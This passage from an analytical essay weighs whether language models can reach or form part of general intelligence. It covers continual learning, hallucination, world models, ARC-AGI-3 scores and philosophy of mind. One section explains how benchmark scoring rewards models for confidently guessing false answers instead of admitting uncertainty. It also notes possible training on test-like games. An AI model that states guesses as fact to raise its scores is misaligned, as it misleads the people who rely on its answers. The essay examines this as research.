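Patel bases his argument in the Dwarkesh Podcast essay on perhaps a hundred hours spent building small tools for rewriting transcripts and choosing clips. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks and complained that they stayed at five. A human editor improves by noticing small things over months, and Patel thinks this, more than raw intelligence, makes people useful. He compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes, which would never produce a saxophonist, however many notes there were. He estimated that if AI progress stopped that day, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

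This argument covers the models of 2025 and successors that lack continual learning, the ability to acquire and keep new skills after the main training ends. Patel expected somebody to solve the problem, and gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn white-collar work on the job as easily and quickly as a person.

Sutton's objection is more basic. He accepts the definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A system with a goal can act, see what happens and adjust. He argues that a language model learns what people said in a given situation, so it can predict what a person would say but not what the world will do. Its weights don't change when something unexpected happens during use. He concludes that the model has no standard by which anything it does is right or wrong, and therefore no real knowledge.

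In *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025, Patel challenged Sutton by arguing that models do change course within a conversation when an approach fails. He added that models that reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad seem to have the goal of solving the problem. Sutton answered that mathematics is different because a machine can compute the consequences of a step, whereas the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

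Patel has the stronger argument about training. When a checking program marks a model's output, there is a right answer, and training moves the model towards it. Sutton has the stronger argument about what happens after release, when ordinary conversations have no checker and don't update the model. He is also less dismissive of language models than he first sounds. On the Sequoia podcast he called them an amazing scientific breakthrough in language, which he put at 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He objects to treating language as all of intelligence.

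Park reaches a similar conclusion from neuroscience. Psychologists distinguish explicit memory, which covers events and facts, from implicit memory, which covers habits and skills such as riding a bicycle. Explicit memory can form after a single experience, with the help of the hippocampus. Implicit memory builds up through repetition, as the brain adjusts to the difference between expected and actual rewards. Park argues that LLM training resembles the formation of implicit memory because it is gradual, driven by error and spread across the whole network. In people, planning, reasoning and awareness of one's own knowledge depend on explicit memory. He infers that LLMs can't fully acquire these abilities without an explicit memory system.

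The weak point in Park's argument is the inference that models share the limits of human habit because they work by a similar mechanism. Models already do mathematics far beyond anything a person could do by habit. Park replies that they have seen more text than anyone reads in a lifetime and can practise with almost no effort, so they can learn by repetition what people must work out. That may be true, but it makes his view hard to refute, because he can take any failure as evidence for it and attribute any success to more extensive practice. He recognizes the problem and proposes a fair test, in which developers would train a model without any multiplication exercises, then teach it only addition and the definition of multiplication. If it could then multiply large numbers, that would be strong evidence of explicit memory.

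His evidence from brain injuries is also mixed. Damage to the hippocampus impairs people's ability to imagine future events, which supports him. But he also cites patients who lost their memory for events but kept their language and the general knowledge that he thinks logical reasoning depends on. Patient H.M., the most famous case, could form almost no new memories of events after brain surgery in 1953. He still scored normally on intelligence tests, though he could not live independently. H.M. was generally intelligent if the definition is based on the abilities a person has now, but he had lost a good part of his intelligence if it is based on acquiring new abilities, as Chollet's is. Whether frozen weights rule out general intelligence in a model also depends on which definition is used.

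### Whether notes and long inputs are enough

*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a commentary on the interview, replies that continual learning "can be a property of a system" even if the LLM inside it never changes. The practical question is how much of human learning a store outside the model can replace, which is separate from whether that store belongs to the intelligent system.

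A context window can probably replace more of the learning after training than Patel's saxophone comparison suggests. He imagines passing on only written instructions, but the window can also hold the work itself, including a hundred paragraphs he has corrected. In his experience, one rewritten paragraph taught the model more than his instructions had. But the window has limited space. An assistant that reads and writes 20,000 tokens a day would fill a million-token window in 50 working days, and six months of work, the period in Patel's bet, would come to about 2.5 million tokens. Audio and video would fill the window much sooner.

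Park has several objections to databases, some stronger than others. He says the system must decide whether information is worth storing when it first encounters it, although the information's value often becomes clear only later. That is a fair criticism of saved notes, but a company can store entire transcripts and decide later what matters. His point about a continuous stream of sights and sounds is stronger, because converting all of it to text and searching it in time for a split-second decision would take too much computation. He adds that a model has no access to the contents of its database until software inserts a passage. It therefore can't tell in advance whether a search is worthwhile, although software could give it a table of contents.

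Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher who commented under Patel's essay, doubts that humans and machines learn in fundamentally different ways. He says people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is close to reinforcement learning. In his view, current models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but these are differences of degree and models are improving on both. He also thinks that for many useful tasks, including programming, something other than a lack of learning on the job holds models back. He suspects that some ordinary further training would have been enough for Patel's transcripts if anyone had offered it as a convenient product.

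These disagreements lead to different forecasts. Another commenter, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, put even odds on flexible learning by the end of 2028, because he expects AI to speed up AI research. He imagines companies retraining a model every week, then every day, on what it did at work. In December 2025 Patel predicted, in another Dwarkesh Podcast essay, that companies would release something called continual learning within a year, but that reaching a human level might take another five to ten years. He compared this to learning within the context window, which has kept improving since GPT-3 introduced it. He also came to see less conflict between his views and Sutton's. In StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast*, a transcript of his later reflections, Patel expects LLMs to reach AGI first and then build successors on Sutton's principles.

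### Attempts to make the weights keep learning

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The first part of his cure is to give every weight its own step size, which sets how far the weight moves in response to an error. The network learns these step sizes as well as the weights. In the café example, if the price of coffee were well supported, the weight a would have a step size near zero. The bill for $7 would then raise only b, from 0 to 4, and the model would get both bills right. In a large network, any one example would barely move most weights but would quickly move the few that should change.

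A network starts with random weights, and training gradually reduces their variety, which leaves the network less able to learn new things. Continual backprop, a method Sutton and his colleagues published in *Nature*, keeps adding new units with random weights. Ordinary training then strengthens the ones that turn out to be useful.

Sutton hopes these will together produce far better continual learning within a couple of years. Javed says nobody could simply apply them to an existing model, because the step sizes have to develop during the original training. Oak Lab would still need to train a new foundation model from scratch, and Javed expects it to perform worse than current models before it gets better.

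Other researchers leave most of the model unchanged and add a separate memory that changes during use. This is one form of test-time training, in which some weights change while the system processes a user's input. Titans, a 2024 design, has a memory module that stores more when its input is surprising, and its older contents gradually decay. Park approves of the forgetting but objects that Titans still learns from prediction errors. He instead specifies a memory that links things because they occurred together, whether or not the model predicted them.

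The shop owner's correction can illustrate it. Suppose the memory has 10,000 units and her message activates three of them, one each for Leeds, vans and the school. The system immediately strengthens the connections between these three. If a later message about vans in Leeds activates the first two, their connections activate the third, and the system recovers the whole episode, including the reason. Since each event uses so few units, two similar events can use mostly different ones, so storing one does little harm to the other. Park lists eight requirements of this kind and reviews several designs that meet some of them. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone will build a system that meets all eight.

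Researchers have not yet solved this problem. In August 2026 Akinrele and colleagues still listed catastrophic forgetting among the risks of retraining and of knowledge editing (changing selected facts directly in the weights). They found that current systems still keep memory largely outside the model. Some newer methods let a model reason in internal numbers instead of written words, but most of these retain nothing between interactions.

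### Why models state falsehoods confidently

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) describes lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that cited cases a model had invented. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. Park attributes them to missing memory, arguing that a model has no record of where it learned something and so can't check whether it learned it at all. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more detailed explanation, with one part for each of the two stages of training.

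The first part concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from the first stage should give false answers to at least about 20% of birthday questions. The number of facts that appear once helps estimate how many never appear, much as a birdwatcher who keeps seeing new species can infer that many more remain unseen. More training on the same text can't teach the model a birthday that the text doesn't contain.

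Kalai and colleagues derive this from a more general result. They turn the model into a classifier that labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They then prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − δ

where δ measures one kind of miscalibration. A calibrated model's probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, as with a forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain on days of which 70% turn out wet. For a birthday there are two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones. If the classifier is wrong 10% of the time and δ is zero, the model must answer falsely at least 19.5% of the time. The first stage of training pushes δ towards zero, because a model that could lower its error by rescaling its probabilities would do so.

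Hallucination is still avoidable. A program that answers only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise outputs "I don't know", never hallucinates. The first stage of training doesn't produce such a program because it would be a poor model of human text. The second stage could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often teaches the model to guess instead, because of how people score models.

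Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right about a date. On a test that gives one point for a correct answer and zero otherwise, guessing scores 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" scores 0. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so abstaining is better. Now suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. On the other 40, one abstains and the other guesses, with a 30% success rate. Without the penalty, the guessing model scores 72 and the abstaining model scores 60. With the penalty, the same answers give the guessing model 44, while the abstaining model still scores 60.

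Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its marking guide an admission of ignorance might still score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood. They propose that each question should state how confident the model has to be before answering. For a threshold t, a right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1 − t) points. A model with a probability p of being right would then score p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average by answering, which is above zero only if p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 at 75% and 9 at 90%. At the 90% threshold, a model that is 80% sure would lose a point on average by answering.

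This explains what training for high scores would favour, but not how many of a given model's falsehoods come from the scoring. Developers also train models in ways that have reduced hallucination. Training on more facts is not a simple remedy either. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and others in which further training on new information first lowered the rate of hallucination and later raised it.

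### Whether a model can tell what it knows

A model can decline to answer at the right times only if it has some internal signal that separates its good answers from its guesses. There is evidence that models contain some information about their uncertainty, even when their answers sound certain. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training, and less so after reinforcement learning. Other studies found that a model's internal activity partly predicts whether its answer is true.

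Models are less impressive at using this information. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, when the correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-R1, a related model trained to reason in writing, could count the letters reliably by spelling the word out. This suggests that V3's mistake had little to do with missing knowledge. Models receive text as tokens rather than individual letters, and spelling the word out gets around that.

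Park doubts that this amounts to self-knowledge. He cites a 2023 study that found a model's written reasoning often fails to reflect what determined its answer, and a 2024 study in which models could not reliably correct their own logical errors without outside help. Both studies are weak evidence about current performance because they predate the leading models of late 2026, most of which routinely write out long reasoning. Akinrele and colleagues still describe self-monitoring as limited, but they are surveying research that was largely done on older models.

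More fundamentally, he claims that a model outputs "I don't know" because training rewarded those words, not because it has examined its own knowledge. He may be right, but the distinction matters less than he suggests. If a system abstains when it would probably have been wrong, including on unfamiliar kinds of question, it has the ability its users need. Tests can settle whether models can do this on kinds of question they weren't trained on.

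### The model, its training or the product

Asking what an engineer would have to change to close a gap helps locate it. If an assistant loses a conversation overnight, an engineer could fix this by storing the transcript and feeding the right parts back in, without changing the model. That gap is in the product, because supplying memory is part of what the harness does.

If the assistant retrieves two contradictory messages and follows the outdated one, better storage may not help. Developers can change the product to label each message with a date, but if the model still ignores the newer one, the fault is in the model. Learning a skill from a handful of corrections is even harder, because the training method needs many examples and puts old knowledge at risk. Changes to the product would not fix this. If Javed is right that the solution has to be present from the start of training, every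 existing model also has this gap.

Language models produce confident falsehoods for more than one reason. No model can contain a birthday that was absent from its training text, though a product built on the model can look it up. Inventing a date is mostly a fault of training, at least where the model already has some internal signal that it is guessing. Developers could correct much of this by rewarding models for declining to answer when unsure, which would not require a new kind of memory.

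## The physical world and unfamiliar environments

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, thinks language models lack something more basic than lasting memory. In his view they don't understand how the physical world behaves, and more text won't teach them. He made the case at a summit in India in February 2026, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. His argument has three premises:

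1. Text carries too little information about the world for a system to reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone.
2. An agent has to predict the consequences of its actions, and LLMs cannot do this.
3. Generative methods, which predict the data themselves, work for language because language comes in discrete units. They fail on continuous, noisy data such as video.

He concludes that human-level AI needs a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict what would happen, including the results of its own actions. To show how far off this is, he points out that no robot can yet do what a cat can do.

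### How much a child sees

LeCun puts the public text on the internet at about 10¹⁴ bytes and says that a child takes in roughly as much through the eyes in the first four years of life. Le (2025), in *Model Distillation*, reproduces an earlier version of the comparison with its assumptions. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in four years, or 11 hours a day. Each eye has about a million optic nerve fibres, and each fibre carries 10 bytes a second:

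16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

In that version, the largest models were trained on about 10¹³ bytes of text and the child had seen 50 times as much data, though its rounded figures give a ratio closer to 100.

Over the same waking hours, the 2026 figure of 10¹⁴ bytes is about 1.7 million bytes a second, or a little under one byte a second from each fibre. The estimate for the child has therefore fallen about tenfold while the estimate for text has risen tenfold, so the two are now roughly equal. LeCun still draws the same conclusion, but he now stresses that the total is a small amount of video, about what people upload to YouTube in half an hour. Since the totals are equal, his argument has to depend on what text leaves out rather than on how much text there is.

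Byte counts also exaggerate how much there is to learn from looking. At 1.7 million bytes a second, a child who stares at a blank wall for a minute takes in 100 million bytes, but one sentence could describe nearly all of it. Common estimates of what the optic nerves carry range from one to ten million bits a second. Over four years, that would be between 7 × 10¹² and 7 × 10¹³ bytes, less than LeCun's figure for text. Text is repetitive too, so a fair comparison would have to compress both the text and the visual data.

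LeCun's answer, in Le's notes, is that self-supervised learning needs redundancy because it works by predicting one part of the data from another. He has a point, since a stream of random digits has no redundancy and nobody could learn anything from it. But this also means that we can't judge which source teaches more by counting bytes. Children born blind can grow up generally intelligent without any of the 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data. They still learn about the physical world by touch, sound and movement, so their example doesn't refute LeCun's wider view.

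Children also learn from much less language than models do. *AI Learning Efficiency* calculates that a child who heard 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day would reach about 105 million words by the age of four, and says even that estimate is far too high. A model trained on 10¹³ tokens has read about 70,000 times as many words. LeCun could argue that sights and sounds make up the difference. The essay instead emphasizes that a general intelligence would learn more from each example, and driving seems to support this. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* notes that Florida requires learners to complete 50 hours of supervised driving. The AI in Waymo's driverless cars, which is not a language model, has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. That AI has had plenty of visual data but has still needed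 far more practice than a person.

Text also reveals a lot about the physical world, because people write about what they have seen. In the Hendrycks scheme, GPT-5 scores nine out of ten for general knowledge, which includes knowing what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. Text is a much worse guide to how hard a robot can squeeze the bottle, because people rarely know how much force their own fingers use. Images and video can fill some of the gaps, and most leading models now train on images as well as text. LeCun's first premise, as he words it, is about training only on text, so it applies to few leading models.

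### Predicting a scene without drawing it

The third premise concerns the method of training, so it would still apply to a model trained on every video on YouTube. An LLM assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, which might contain 100,000 tokens. No model could do this for every possible next frame of a video. Even a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours has 16⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible arrangements, a number with 4,933 digits.

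A model that predicts each pixel separately has trouble with uncertainty. Suppose a leaf is equally likely to blow left or right, so that a pixel on the left will be either 1 (leaf) or 0 (no leaf). If training penalizes the square of the error, the best prediction is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 either way. Predicting 0 or 1 would give an average squared error of 0.5. The model therefore learns to draw a faint smear on both sides, which matches neither possible outcome.

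LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called an encoder turns the part of a video that the system has seen into a list of numbers, s₁. An encoder also turns the part still to come into a list of numbers, s₂. A second network, the predictor, then tries to calculate s₂ from s₁, and training reduces

error = ‖predictor(s₁, a) − s₂‖²

where a is an action, if the system is learning what actions do. Unlike next-token prediction, this scores only the distance between two summaries, so the system never has to produce the video itself.

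Suppose an encoder summarises each moment of a video of a car passing a row of trees by keeping only the car's position and speed. If these are 30 metres and 10 metres a second, the right prediction for one second later is 40 metres and 10 metres a second. Neither summary includes the leaves, so their movement causes no error. In a real system, the encoder has to learn during training which details are worth keeping.

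This freedom creates a problem called collapse. An encoder that gave the same numbers for every video would reduce the prediction error to zero without learning anything. One way to prevent this is to add a penalty when the summaries of different videos are too alike. LLMs don't have this problem because their training text fixes the right answer.

A robot can use such a system to plan. The encoder summarizes the current camera view and a picture of the goal, and the predictor estimates the result of various movements. The robot then makes the movement whose predicted result is closest to the goal. According to Transformer, a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 learned to move particular objects on command without having seen them before.

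Dina (2026) writes in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that LeCun left Meta to start Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI), which reportedly raised $1 billion in its first funding round. Meta built V-JEPA 2, so it is evidence for the architecture but not for anything AMI has built. AMI also has a much broader aim, which is to build world models that predict the effects of actions in general. In theory, these could help with office work such as planning a launch in a new market. Transformer reports that, for now, simulating actions before choosing one works only on fairly short and specific tasks.

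LeCun's claim that generative methods fail on continuous data is too strong. Transformer points out that generative world models already make photorealistic images and help to train self-driving cars. Such models can avoid the blur that comes from averaging possible outcomes by producing one plausible outcome instead. A plausible video may still be a wrong prediction, and LeCun may be right that generating every leaf wastes effort. These would be reasons to prefer another method, but they don't show that generative methods fail.

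### Whether sequence models contain a map

Researchers can test whether a model has a world model by training it on data from a world whose structure they know. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) describes such a test using the streets of Manhattan. The researchers trained models with the design of GPT-2, an early LLM, on routes based on taxi rides. The models learned to produce good routes without being given a map. But the street maps that the researchers reconstructed from the models' output looked very little like Manhattan, and the models' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours.

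Their tests for a map compare the continuations a model allows after two rides. If the rides start in different places but end at the same corner, a model with a coherent map should allow the same continuations after both, because the same streets lead on from there however the driver arrived. If the rides end at different corners, the model should recognize continuations that are legal after only one of them. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), which uses the same benchmark, requires the model to give such a continuation a probability above 1% after the ride where it is legal and below 1% after the other.

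A model can fail these tests and still plan most rides correctly, because most rides resemble ones from its training. A detour requires a series of turns that was rare in that training, and without an internal map the model is more likely to make mistakes.

These were small models trained only on taxi rides, so we can't tell from the results what a commercial LLM has learned. Part of the failure also came from the models having too few layers. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a retest with 48 layers instead of the original 12. Adding layers improved performance substantially, while making each layer wider hardly helped. Extra layers give a model more steps to track its position through a long series of turns. The paper's method also trains the model to predict its next internal state along with the next token, which brings it closer to JEPA.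 The 2024 result is therefore weak evidence that predicting sequences can never produce a good map.

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tests whether models learn the laws behind their data, which are harder to acquire than a map. When the data leave several explanations open, every learning system tends towards some of them, and researchers call this tendency its inductive bias. The paper's probe trains a model further on many small artificial datasets, all consistent with the supposed laws, and examines how the model extrapolates from each one. A model that had learned Newtonian mechanics from planetary orbits should extrapolate in line with it. The models in the study predicted orbits well but did not apply Newton's laws when adapted to new physics problems. This is not so surprising, since ancient astronomers predicted the positions of planets quite well by combining circles,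 without knowing about gravity.

All of these experiments test for a world model inside the network, but an agent could also keep one elsewhere. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) defines an agent's world model as the record the agent maintains of its task, surroundings, tools and own state. An item belongs to the record if the agent can use it to choose, check or revise a later action. By this definition, a street map in a file would count, as long as the LLM consulted it and kept it up to date. The paper also suggests a behavioural test, in which an agent is acting with a world model if it responds to a tool error by identifying the kind of error and changing its approach, rather than simply repeating the same request.

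### Robots built on language models

To control a robot with a language model, developers start with a model that also takes images (the backbone) and train it further on recordings of robots at work until it outputs movements. One method divides the range of each movement into 256 steps and treats every step as a token. For an arm that can move one metre sideways, a step is about four millimetres. This is coarse, but the camera supplies a new picture after each movement, so the model can correct errors. The backbone contributes what it learned from text and images, such as what a bracket looks like and what "the bin on the left" means.

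Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on live Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS. This is good evidence that systems descended from language models can handle some continuous, noisy data, such as camera images and arm movements.

The robot's success at sorting parts is much weaker evidence of a general ability to act in the physical world. A 4% failure rate means 40 mistakes in every thousand parts, and a factory can keep its lighting, parts and bins much the same from day to day. Success there doesn't show whether the same robot could manage an unfamiliar kitchen. LeCun's comparison was about the kind of control a cat has when it jumps onto a shelf it has never seen before.

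### Games without instructions

Acting in an unfamiliar place also means working out what can be done there and what is worth doing. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of this ability without the noise and friction of the physical world. The test is the third in the series of puzzles that Chollet began in 2019, and the first made of games.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours, and has at most five keys, an undo button and the option to click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, and nothing changes until the player acts. The designers left out letters, numbers and recognizable pictures to keep learned knowledge from helping. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine the rules the player has discovered.

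ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, says it measures how well a model explores, works out the rules, sets goals, and plans. It tests goal-setting only in a narrow sense, because the standard instructions tell every model that it is playing a game and should win. The model only has to recognize what counts as winning.

A player scores well by finishing levels in few actions. If a person needs h actions and the AI needs a, the AI's score for the level is

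(h / a)²

with a cap slightly above the human standard. An AI that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 therefore gets 1%, not 10%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. An AI that finished the first three levels at the human pace and then got stuck would score (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it had needed twice as many actions as a person on each of them, it would score 10%.

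The scoring formula counts only actions in the game, so an AI can reason for an hour between two moves without lowering its score. *ARC-AGI-3* uses actions as a proxy for data, time, computation and risk, which it calls an "opinionated decision". Counting actions suits a claim about learning from little experience, but someone interested in how quickly an AI thinks would want a different measure.

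ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. It had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished, so every game is within human reach, but a typical person might fail many of them. The standard number of actions for a level comes from the middle of the group who completed it, which leaves out everyone who gave up.

A model might fail a game because it has trouble reading the grid, not because it fails to explore. *DiG-bench* (2026) tries to separate these causes by rebuilding the logic of five of the games in short strings of text, though the match is rough because some of the puzzles depend on space. ARC Prize found evidence that reading the grid was not the main obstacle. With a harness built by outside researchers, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, so it could evidently read the screen. On another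 game it scored 0% with or without the harness.

### From 0.5% to 62.7%

In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) predicted that the games would require new abilities from AI, and listed exploration first. A 2025 preview of the games had already suggested the same. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best system in the preview, which scored 12.58%, was a smaller network that learned by trial and error, not a language model. The survey concluded that even systems that did well on fixed puzzles could not learn on their own.

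The best scores since then, on the 55 games that ARC Prize keeps for testing commercial models, have been:

| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---:|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

A model could score 0.50% by finishing only the introductory level, at the human pace, in four of the 55 games.

The three scores are comparable because ARC Prize gave every model the same plain interface, which lets a model pass notes to itself from one turn to the next. However, the amount of reasoning differed slightly. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that there was time to test that model only on its "high" reasoning setting, while Astra's 62.7% comes from its "max" setting. Astra scored 54.8% on "high" and 17.5% on "low". Companies define these settings differently, but the rise from July to September is large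 whether we use Astra's "high" or "max" score.

OpenAI argued in July that the plain interface made its models look worse than they were. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 using that interface, which discarded the model's hidden reasoning after every action. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes keeping that reasoning and summarizing older material instead of cutting it off. With these settings, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such company-specific settings to keep the comparison fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

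ARC Prize's policy makes sense for ranking models, but OpenAI's result matters more for judging whether a model can explore, because a model that keeps losing the reasons for its earlier moves will look as if it can't. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning and about 37 points lower on the plain interface. That gap probably has more to do with memory between moves than with an inability to explore.

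The notes that Astra passed to itself also count as a world model, written in text, under Upreti and colleagues' definition. ARC Prize found that the notes recorded where objects were, how those objects affected one another and which actions had to come next, in a shorthand the model made up for each game. One note reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west".

In a separate trial, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, others for fighting and for the guards' patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize rightly treats this as the joint performance of the model and its tools. *Schema* (2026) builds agents around the same idea. They learn an unknown environment by writing a program that represents it. LeCun's claim that LLMs cannot predict the consequences of actions is hard to maintain given this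 evidence, at least in worlds that a short program can describe.

ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and don't represent the complexity of real life. In a game without chance, the same key in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player needs to try it only once. Someone learning to light an old gas stove may need several attempts to find out whether the last one failed because of their technique or the draught. Real life also doesn't start with an easy level designed to teach the controls. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people may look back on it as the model that created AGI. ARC Prize called the scores a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI.

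It is also unclear how much training the models had on similar games. The 2025 preview had already made the format public, so any company could have generated thousands of them to train on. *ARC-AGI-3* reports signs of such training on the earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although the instructions mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. The private games use mostly different rules from the public ones, so a company couldn't train its models on the answers, but it could still train them extensively on exploring grids.

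If practice explains the rise, the rise would still be evidence against the claim that language models lack the ability to explore, because it would show that developers can train them to do so. It would be weaker evidence of intelligence under Chollet's definition, which takes into account how much practice a system needed. The people who set the human standard had not practised any of these games, whereas companies seldom disclose what their models trained on.

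## What makes something a component of an intelligent system

GPT-6 Astra did much better at unfamiliar games when the software around it kept the model's earlier reasoning. That software contained nothing about the games, and the model couldn't retain enough of its work without it, so the high score should be attributed to the two together. Claim B, that an LLM can be a component of an AGI, is about combinations like this one. Evaluating the claim requires a way to tell a component from the other things a system uses or contains.

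### Parts, tools, interfaces and precursors

A component's work helps explain what the whole system can do. A pendulum clock gives some easy cases. The escapement, which lets the gears advance one tooth at a time, is a component of the clock's timekeeping. The winding key is a tool, which the owner uses once a week and then puts away. The dial is an interface, because it shows the time without helping to keep it. The water clock is a precursor, because people learned about timekeeping from it but a pendulum clock doesn't contain one.

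A future AGI might consult an LLM now and then as a tool, or use one only to talk to people. Researchers might also learn a great deal from LLMs and then build an AGI that doesn't contain one. Claim B is true only if the LLM would provide some of the abilities that make the system general.

Three questions help to decide whether something is a component:

- What fails when someone removes it?
- Does its work explain the ability of the whole?
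- Is it integrated, so that it and the rest of the system keep affecting each other, or does the system merely consult it?

The removal test alone counts some things that aren't components. A person whose heart stops can no longer multiply, but the heart isn't part of her arithmetic, since its beating doesn't explain why she says 7 × 8 is 56 rather than 54. The test can also miss components. Many aeroplanes can fly on one of their two engines, but both engines are components. The integration test resembles a rule that the philosopher Carl Craver proposed for neuroscience in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). On his account, a part belongs to a mechanism if both changing the part changes what the whole does and activating the whole changes the part.

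Whether something is a component of an intelligent system depends on the system and the ability in question, so nobody can settle it by examining the object alone. A calculator is a tool for an accountant because she consults it, typing in a sum and reading off the answer. Without it, she works more slowly and makes more mistakes in long columns. The calculator explains why her totals are right, but not why she added those particular figures. The same circuit becomes a component in an autopilot, where each result moves the rudder and the movement changes the next figures to come in.

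### Abilities that no single part has

One objection to counting an LLM as part of a thinking system is that it doesn't really think. The best-known argument of this general kind is the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980. Searle imagines himself in a room with a rule book, written in English, for matching Chinese characters to other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's, although he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He argues that a computer running a program has nothing he lacks in the room, so running a program can't be enough for understanding.

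The systems reply is that Searle is only one part of the room. The system that understands Chinese, if anything does, consists of the man, the book and the scraps of paper he works on. Searle responded that he could memorize the whole book and work outdoors, and that he would then contain the entire system and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two systems, and that his own failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the other system fails to understand it.

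The systems reply shows that a whole doesn't necessarily lack what one of its parts lacks. No single neuron can speak French, but some people can. The reply doesn't prove that the room understands anything, and Searle complained that his critics simply assumed that it did. But Claim B is about abilities and doesn't require understanding, and Searle's story already grants that the room can answer questions in Chinese while the man by himself can't. The answers are good because of the rules in the book. The man only carries out those rules, and any patient person who reads English could replace him.

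A notebook is a harder case than a calculator. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up its address there, while Inga, whose memory is normal, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was at that address before he looked it up, just as Inga did before she recalled it. They count the notebook as part of his mind because he always has it with him, can easily get at its contents and trusts what he finds there. An old address book in the attic would not meet these conditions.

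Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that being connected to a mental process isn't the same as being part of one. Inga's memory also does things that Otto's notebook doesn't. If she learns that the museum has moved, she may stop expecting to pass the bakery next to the old building, whereas Otto's other notes stay the same until he rewrites them. This is a good reason to deny that a notebook works like human memory. But Otto can still find the museum, and the notebook helps explain that ability, since he gets lost without it.

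Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, apply a similar idea to language agents, which are systems that combine an LLM with stored records and a program for using them. They argue that the best candidates for such an agent's beliefs are sentences in its memory file, because of how the rest of the system uses them. The LLM alone has no such file. If they are right, the agent can have a lasting belief about who is coming to a party even though the LLM inside it does not.

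### Language and thought in the brain

The human brain's language areas are probably the most natural comparison for an LLM. In brain scans, these areas, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes, respond strongly when people read or hear sentences but little when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or listen to music. Reading program code, which resembles language, mainly engages a different network.

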